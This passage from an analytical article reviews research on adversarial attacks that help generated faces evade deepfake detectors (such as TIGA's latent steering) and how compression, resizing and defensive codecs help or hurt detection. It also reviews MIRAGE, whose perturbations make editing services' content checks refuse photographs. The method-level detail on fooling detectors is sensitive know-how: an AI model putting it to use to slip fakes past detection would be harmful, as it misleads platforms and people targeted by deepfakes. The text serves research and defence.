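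response = [ D(z + ρu) − D(z − ρu) ] / 2ρ

where D is the detector's probability that the decoded picture is real. Three other detectors, whose gradients the attacker can compute, suggest promising directions. TIGA combines the directions according to their responses and shifts the latent accordingly. The shifts are largest in the early steps, which largely determine the layout and colours, and later steps turn the result into a coherent picture. TIGA also halves the high-frequency part of each shift.

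Du and colleagues generated faces of 512 × 512 pixels and compared TIGA with attacks that perturbed finished faces by up to 16 levels. The table shows the results against ResNet-50 retrained as a detector. The first column gives the share of detected fakes that each attack made pass as real. The next three give the share of all attacked pictures that the detector still classified as real after processing. BRISQUE estimates how distorted a picture looks without comparing it to an original, and lower scores are better.

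| Attack | Unprocessed | JPEG quality 30 | JPEG quality 10 | Resized to a quarter | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGA | 100% | 90.64% | 97.29% | 78.42% | 20.4 |
| Single-step | 86.64% | 84.14% | 93.71% | 38.29% | 87.4 |
| PGD | 28.15% | 29.43% | 88.43% | 6.14% | 36.4 |
| Square | 99.14% | 69.57% | 93.43% | 9.14% | 69.2 |
| SimBA | 78.63% | 2.43% | 86.00% | 1.57% | 26.8 |

TIGA's 97.29% at quality 10 is less impressive than it sounds, because compression that strong probably makes this detector call many fakes real by itself. SimBA, another query-based attack, was almost useless at quality 30 but reached 86% at quality 10. The test included no unattacked pictures, so it can't confirm this explanation.

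PGD's success rate was 28.15% before compression and 29.43% at quality 30, so the low rate after compression is not evidence that compression destroyed its perturbations. PGD was weak here because Du and colleagues computed its perturbations on another detector and relied on them to transfer, whereas TIGA could query the target. When EfficientNet-B0 was the target, PGD's success rate rose from 83.27% before compression to 98.57% at quality 30, close to TIGA's 99.86%.

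The results for resizing are stronger evidence for TIGA. Square and SimBA could also query the target, and both worked well on unprocessed pictures. Shrinking the pictures reduced their success rates to below 10%, while TIGA's was still 78.42%. At quality 30, the single-step attack survived nearly as well as TIGA, but its BRISQUE score was much worse. Du and colleagues did not ask people to judge the faces and give no BRISQUE score for unattacked ones, so it is unclear how much TIGA itself degrades them.

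### The cost in fidelity

Du and colleagues acknowledge that TIGA can change hair colour or skin tone slightly more than attacks on finished pictures do. When they removed the search that queries the target, broad colour shifts appeared and the average BRISQUE score rose from 20.2 to 52.5. They argue that an evader only needs a natural-looking face that fits the description given to the generator. That is reasonable for a fake profile picture of an invented person, but a deepfake of a known politician must also be recognisable as that person.

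L-infinity and L2 cannot properly measure how much a perturbation changes a person's appearance. If a generated strand of hair moves by two pixels, many pixel values change a lot but the person looks the same. A small, even shift in skin tone changes each pixel only slightly, yet someone who knows the person may notice it. BRISQUE misses both changes because it doesn't compare the face with the intended one.

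The contest that Kim and colleagues entered used more suitable measures, comparing facial landmark positions with a reference and checking the person's identity with a face recogniser. Even these can miss a change of hair colour, since a good recogniser should identify someone with dyed hair. Du and colleagues generated pairs of attacked and unattacked faces from the same starting noise and description. They could have used these pairs to measure changes in identity, colouring and expression, but they report no such measurements.

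Steering a generator from random noise cannot protect an existing photograph, because it produces a different picture. The owner can instead add a perturbation or edit the photograph, but *Demiguise Attack* notes that earlier attacks which shifted hues or recoloured objects often produced unrealistic pictures that people easily noticed.

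## When lossy sharing protects a detector and when it does not

Re-encoding a perturbed fake can help a detector by removing the perturbation, but it can also hurt detection by erasing the faint traces of generation or face-swapping that the detector relies on. The perturbation and these traces often consist of fine detail, which the encoder rounds in the same way.

A test needs two control groups to separate the effects of the perturbation from those of compression. The first is the same fakes, re-encoded without the perturbation. If 60 of 100 perturbed fakes still pass as real after re-encoding, some of them might have passed without the perturbation because compression had hidden what gave them away. The second is re-encoded real photographs. If compression makes a detector call more pictures fake in general, the detector will catch more perturbed fakes but also flag more genuine pictures.

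### A break-even example

Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold flags the following shares of pictures. The figures are invented.

| Pictures flagged as fake | Original file | After sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fakes | 95% | 80% |
| Perturbed fakes | 2% | 40% |
| Real photographs | 5% | 5% |

After sharing, 60% of the perturbed fakes pass as real, and so do 20% of the unperturbed ones. The perturbation raises the pass rate by 40 percentage points, compared with 93 in the original files.

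Sharing costs the detector 15 points on ordinary fakes and gains it 38 on perturbed ones. If p is the share of fakes that carry a perturbation, overall detection improves only when

38p > 15(1 − p), or p > 15 / (15 + 38) ≈ 28%

| Share of fakes that are perturbed | Caught in the original files | Caught after sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.7% | 76.0% |
| 28.3% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 60.0% |

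Re-encoding makes this detector worse overall if few people who post fakes perturb them, even though the detector then catches twenty times as many perturbed fakes.

The break-even point rises when attackers prepare for compression. If sharing raises detection of perturbed fakes from 2% to only 5%, the gain is 3 points and p must exceed 15/18, or about 83%.

Even a small rise in false alarms can outweigh a gain in detection, because most uploads are genuine. In a set of 10,000 uploads that includes 100 fakes, half of them perturbed, sharing lets the detector catch 11 or 12 more fakes. If it also raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%, the detector flags 99 more genuine pictures. The operator can bring the rate back to 5% by using re-encoded genuine pictures to choose a new threshold, but the detector may then miss some of the extra fakes.

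A platform has both versions and could flag a picture if either one looks fake. In the example, this would catch at least 95% of ordinary fakes and at least 40% of perturbed ones. The false-alarm rate could reach 10%, because the detector may wrongly flag different real photographs in each version.

### What compression costs a detector

An older experiment by Lu, Upenik and Ebrahimi, in *Impact of Benign Modifications on Discriminative Performance of Deepfake Detectors*, used no adversarial perturbations, so it measures only the second effect. The detector, Capsule-Forensics, had been trained only on uncompressed frames from FaceForensics++. They tested it on frames from 140 real and 560 fake videos after various kinds of processing.

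Four fifths of the test frames were fake, so a program that called every frame fake would have been 80% accurate. Capsule-Forensics was 80.25% accurate on uncompressed frames. Accuracy alone is therefore not very informative here, but the experiment also gives the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged frames that are fake. Because 80% of the frames were fake, the last two columns of this table can be calculated from accuracy and F1.

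| Processing | Accuracy | AUC | Fakes caught | Real frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 0.714 | 86% | 41% |
| JPEG quality 95 | 78.9% | 0.704 | 85% | 47% |
| JPEG quality 75 | 76.6% | 0.703 | 81% | 40% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 72.1% | 0.692 | 74% | 36% |
| H.264, setting 23 | 76.4% | 0.680 | 83% | 49% |
| H.264, setting 40 | 68.2% | 0.600 | 74% | 54% |
| H.265, setting 28 | 76.5% | 0.615 | 86% | 63% |

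JPEG at quality 50 made the detector miss more fakes but also flag fewer real frames as fake. The AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, hardly changed. Compression had mostly shifted the scores towards "real", so a new threshold could probably recover much of the loss. H.264 at setting 40 increased both kinds of error, which changing the threshold cannot fully correct.

After H.265 compression, the detector caught the same share of fakes as before, but the share of real frames it flagged as fake rose from 41% to 63%. A test on fakes alone would have missed this harm, which is why a test needs real frames as well.

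This detector was weak, with a false alarm rate of 41% before any compression, and newer ones may respond differently. Not all processing hurt detection, since enlarging the frames by 30% raised the AUC to 0.753. Lu and colleagues left the reasons to future experiments.

Developers can reduce the loss by training on compressed material. Perelli, Micheletto and colleagues, in *Robust deepfake detection in compressed videos with scalable network strategies* (2026), point out that much of the earlier work relied on FaceForensics++, which offers only two preset compression levels. Some researchers trained a separate detector for each level, but that takes more computing and storage and fails on videos compressed at a level that none of the detectors was trained on. Others trained on one level and assumed that the detector would also work on the rest, which is often not the case.

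Perelli and colleagues compress each training video at two levels drawn at random from a wide range. They compress whole videos because compressing single frames would leave out the prediction between frames. Their network outputs both the probability that the face is fake and the strength of the compression. They report better detection on compressed videos from two collections, and a small network with the compression output did better than deeper networks without it.

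In the invented example, such training might cut the loss on ordinary fakes from 15 points to 5. If the gain on perturbed fakes stayed at 38 points, the break-even share would fall from 28% to 12%. But the gain might change, because a retrained detector has different weaknesses.

Repeated sharing further weakens both detectors and the perturbations meant to fool them. Guillaro and colleagues found that scores for real and fake pictures overlapped more with every simulated repost, while Liu and colleagues found that a second compression removed many perturbations that had survived the first. Whether another repost helps or hurts a detector therefore depends on whether the perturbation or the gap between real and fake scores disappears faster.

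### Detectors that measure reconstruction

In 2026, Demchenko and colleagues tested detectors that rely on an image generator's autoencoder, using controls that many compression tests lack. They applied the same distortion to perturbed fakes and real photographs, measured how well the detectors separated the two, and repeated the test with unperturbed fakes.

One attack pushes the autoencoder's compact version of the perturbed picture away from that of the original. The other enlarges the difference between the picture and its reconstruction, and was more effective. Without compression, perturbations limited to three or four brightness levels generally reduced the AUC to 0.5 or less, which is no better than guessing.

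JPEG compression at quality 90 helped the detectors slightly because, according to Demchenko and colleagues, it damaged the perturbation. Stronger compression hurt detection more than it helped. Blur also helped slightly at first, then hurt detection as it increased. The detectors also did worse on unperturbed fakes after these distortions, so some of the decline would have happened without an attack.

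Compression may help so little because of how these detectors work. They recognise a fake by its low reconstruction error, and the perturbation raises that error. Compression removes some of the perturbation but adds block edges and other artefacts that the autoencoder did not produce and may reconstruct poorly. If it does, these artefacts keep the fake's error high. Demchenko and colleagues did not test this explanation.

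The attacks did not simulate compression, so an attacker who prepared for JPEG would probably do better. The results are averages over three detectors, shown as curves without exact figures, so the size of the slight improvement at quality 90 is hard to judge. The results are also reported as AUC, because these detectors come without a standard threshold. An operator who set a threshold on uncompressed pictures could see a different balance between missed fakes and false alarms.

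### Compressing before or after the attack

A shared fake is usually perturbed before it is compressed, but someone can also download a compressed picture, perturb it and share it again. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders on ordinary image classifiers in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. They argue that compression moves a picture closer to the boundary between labels, so a smaller perturbation is enough to push it across.

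Their main example uses ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The network labelled 79.26% of unperturbed images correctly. A single-step attack reduced this to 23.38%, and compressing the perturbed images raised it to 45.86%. When the attack came after compression, accuracy was only 8.46%.

The restoration agrees with the early JPEG experiments, in which the attacks were also designed without accounting for compression, but it recovered only about 40% of the lost accuracy.

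The evidence that compressing first strengthens an attack is much weaker, because the baselines conflict. The text gives 23.38% as the accuracy under the ordinary single-step attack, but the main results list 10.03% for the same network, images and budget of 0.03 (with brightness scaled from 0 to 1). Compressing first lowers accuracy by another 15 points if the baseline is 23.38%, but by less than two if it is 10.03%.

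A separate comparison of budgets lists the same pair of results, 10.03% and 8.46%, at a budget of 0.06 instead of 0.03:

| Budget | Ordinary single-step attack | Same attack after JPEG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.10% | 38.20% | 3.9 points |
| 0.04 | 22.80% | 19.50% | 3.3 points |
| 0.06 | 10.03% | 8.46% | 1.6 points |
| 0.08 | 4.50% | 3.80% | 0.7 points |

The gap shrinks in percentage points as the budget grows, although Evans and colleagues write that it widens. JPEG alone also lowers the network's accuracy, by an amount they call moderate but don't report for this experiment. A loss of three or four points would be enough to explain the whole gap at the smaller budgets.

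Their results for projected gradient descent (PGD), the stronger attack, also contradict each other. In the main results for ResNet-18, accuracy was 0.01% under ordinary PGD and 4.73% when the pictures were JPEG-compressed first, so compression weakened the attack. In the comparison of budgets, compression strengthened PGD at a budget of 0.02. The list of default settings also gives attacks on compressed pictures a larger budget than ordinary attacks, although the text describes the budgets as identical.

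Evans and colleagues support their argument with a formula for the robust radius, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It uses Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant K if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most K times as much. With m for the margin after compression, and K₁ and K₂ for the constants of the classifier and the compression, they state

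robust radius ≤ m / (K₁ · K₂)

The inequality should point the other way. A perturbation of size r can lower the margin by at most K₁ · K₂ · r, if K₁ describes how fast the margin changes. It therefore cannot change the label while r is smaller than m / (K₁ · K₂), so the robust radius is at least this large:

robust radius ≥ m / (K₁ · K₂)

If the margin is 3 and the constants multiply to 2, no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can change the label, but the smallest one that does might have a size of 10. When compression reduces the margin, it also lowers the guaranteed minimum of 1.5, but it may not lower the actual minimum of 10.

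JPEG does not fit the formula. With the earlier example's quantization step of 10, moving a coefficient from 24.9 to 25.1 changes its decoded value from 20 to 30. Any smaller change across the boundary at 25 causes the same jump, so JPEG has no finite Lipschitz constant there. Their attacker also perturbs the picture after compression, so the perturbation never passes through JPEG.

Their better evidence comes from tests on 100 correctly classified pictures. For each one, they tested a grid of slightly altered versions, with and without JPEG. As compression became stronger, fewer of these versions kept the correct label and the average margin fell. But here the compression comes after the alteration, the same order that restored accuracy in the main example. The two findings are compatible because compression can make a classifier less reliable on altered pictures in general while still undoing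 an alteration that someone computed without allowing for it.

A perturbation added to a downloaded copy of a shared picture usually has to survive another upload. If the next encoder uses the same quantization steps and block grid as the previous one, it removes most small changes, which helps the detector. Resizing or cropping the picture between the two encodings would remove that advantage.

### Compression as a deliberate defence

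Platforms compress pictures to save storage and bandwidth, so any protection this gives a detector is accidental. A defender can instead place a compressor in front of a model and choose one that removes perturbations well. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with ImageNet classifiers and several codecs, including neural networks trained to compress pictures.

They were especially interested in realism, meaning how closely the decoded pictures as a group resemble natural photographs. A codec can achieve it by inventing detail. If compression has discarded the exact texture of some leaves, a realistic codec fills in a plausible new texture, which may cover what remains of a perturbation. One of the networks, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, so they could compare high and low realism in the same codec.

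The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of four levels. The last column gives its accuracy under the most damaging of several attacks that accounted for the codec.

| Codec in front of the classifier | No attack | Attack that ignores the codec | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 5.19% |
| Hyperprior, a neural codec | 78.73% | 48.76% | 0.98% |
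| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 34.50% |

JPEG's 65.68% is close to the protection a platform provides by accident. Most of that protection disappears once attackers prepare for compression. SHIELD, an earlier defence built from several JPEG qualities, failed for the same reason.

The Hyperprior codec hid the useful gradient but left the classifier behind it as vulnerable as before. An attack that used the codec's own gradients left accuracy at 78.84%, which could easily have misled a less thorough tester into thinking the defence was perfect. Räber and colleagues then trained a separate network to imitate the codec. When they kept the real codec in the forward pass and took the gradients from the imitation, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

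High-realism CRDR preserved more accuracy than low-realism CRDR, though a longer attack removed much of the advantage. On a sample of 5,000 pictures, accuracy with high realism was 36.10% after ten attack steps, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. With low realism, it was 7.68% after 400 steps. The high-realism figure had nearly levelled off, so more steps of the same attack would probably not have reduced it much further, but a better attack still might.

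High-realism CRDR also lowered the classifier's accuracy on unperturbed pictures, from about 81% without any codec to about 62%. Räber and colleagues then placed the codec in front of eleven classifiers already trained to resist perturbations, and it lowered the accuracy of all eleven, with and without an attack.

These experiments did not include deepfake detectors. A codec that invents texture could be a poor choice for them, because a detector has to judge whether a network made the leaves in an image, while an object classifier only needs them to look like leaves. Lu and colleagues tested two neural codecs with Capsule-Forensics. One was HiFiC, which is trained for realism and also appears in *Keep It Real*. By the same calculation as before, HiFiC at its lowest quality raised the share of real frames flagged as fake from 41% to 60%. The other codec, which is not trained for realism,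 raised it to 71% at its lowest quality. In both cases the detector caught roughly as many fakes as before, so nearly all the added errors were on real faces.

Compression of any kind protects a detector less when the attack adds no separate pattern to the image. TIGA, for example, changes the generated face itself, so an encoder cannot remove the attack without also changing visible features of the face.

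### When sharing removes a photograph's protection

Removing a protective perturbation from a photograph harms the person who added it. The photograph may also stay online for years while other people copy and repost it.

*MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) develops a perturbation that protects photographs from commercial image editors. These services check each uploaded picture and refuse to edit it if it appears to break their content rules. The perturbation makes this check wrongly reject a harmless photograph, which blocks editing regardless of the instruction. The photograph's owner has no access to the services' models, so the method computes the perturbation on several openly available models and relies on it to transfer to the services.

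Nasery and colleagues tested 48 photographs of people on three services, with a perturbation budget of 16 levels. All three services refused every photograph before any processing. The table shows the refusals after simulated processing, with the services always in the same order.

| Processing | Service 1 | Service 2 | Service 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shrinking to half size | 100% | 100% | 100% |
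| Simulated screenshot | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crop to the person | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |
| Contrast equalization | 93.8% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 89.6% | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Simulated social-media crop | 73% | 77% | 75% |

The simulated screenshot combines resizing, slight blur and JPEG compression at quality 75. The social-media version crops the photograph to a square around the person, then adjusts the contrast and sharpens it. This version removed the protection from between 11 and 13 of the 48 photographs, depending on the service, although compression and resizing alone removed it from none.

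Nasery and colleagues did not test the three parts of the social-media version separately, but cropping alone seems unlikely to explain the loss, since cropping to the person had almost no effect. The other two steps are more likely causes. While computing the perturbation, MIRAGE applies random crops, resizing, blur, JPEG and flips, much like expectation over transformation, but not contrast changes or sharpening. The protection was weaker after processing that was not included in this step, so adding those two operations would be an obvious next experiment.

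A result of 100% on 48 photographs does not rule out failures. If compression removed the protection from 6% of all photographs, a sample of 48 would still contain no failures about one time in twenty. None of the photographs went through a real platform, where an unknown enhancement filter might have the same effect as the simulated contrast and sharpening steps.

The perturbation was also large. At eight levels, the services refused 90%, 75% and 77% of the photographs before any processing, and at four levels they refused no more than half. Nasery and colleagues report visible artefacts at the higher budgets. An owner who prefers a less visible perturbation therefore starts with less protection, and sharing may reduce it further.

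The figures reflect the perturbation rather than a general tendency to refuse. On a larger set of pictures, the services refused at most about 4% of those perturbed by a query-based attack used for comparison. But the services can change their refusal rules without notice, so a photograph can lose its protection even if nobody processes it again. Nasery and colleagues repeated all their measurements on 10 June 2026 and saw one service's results fluctuate considerably within that month.
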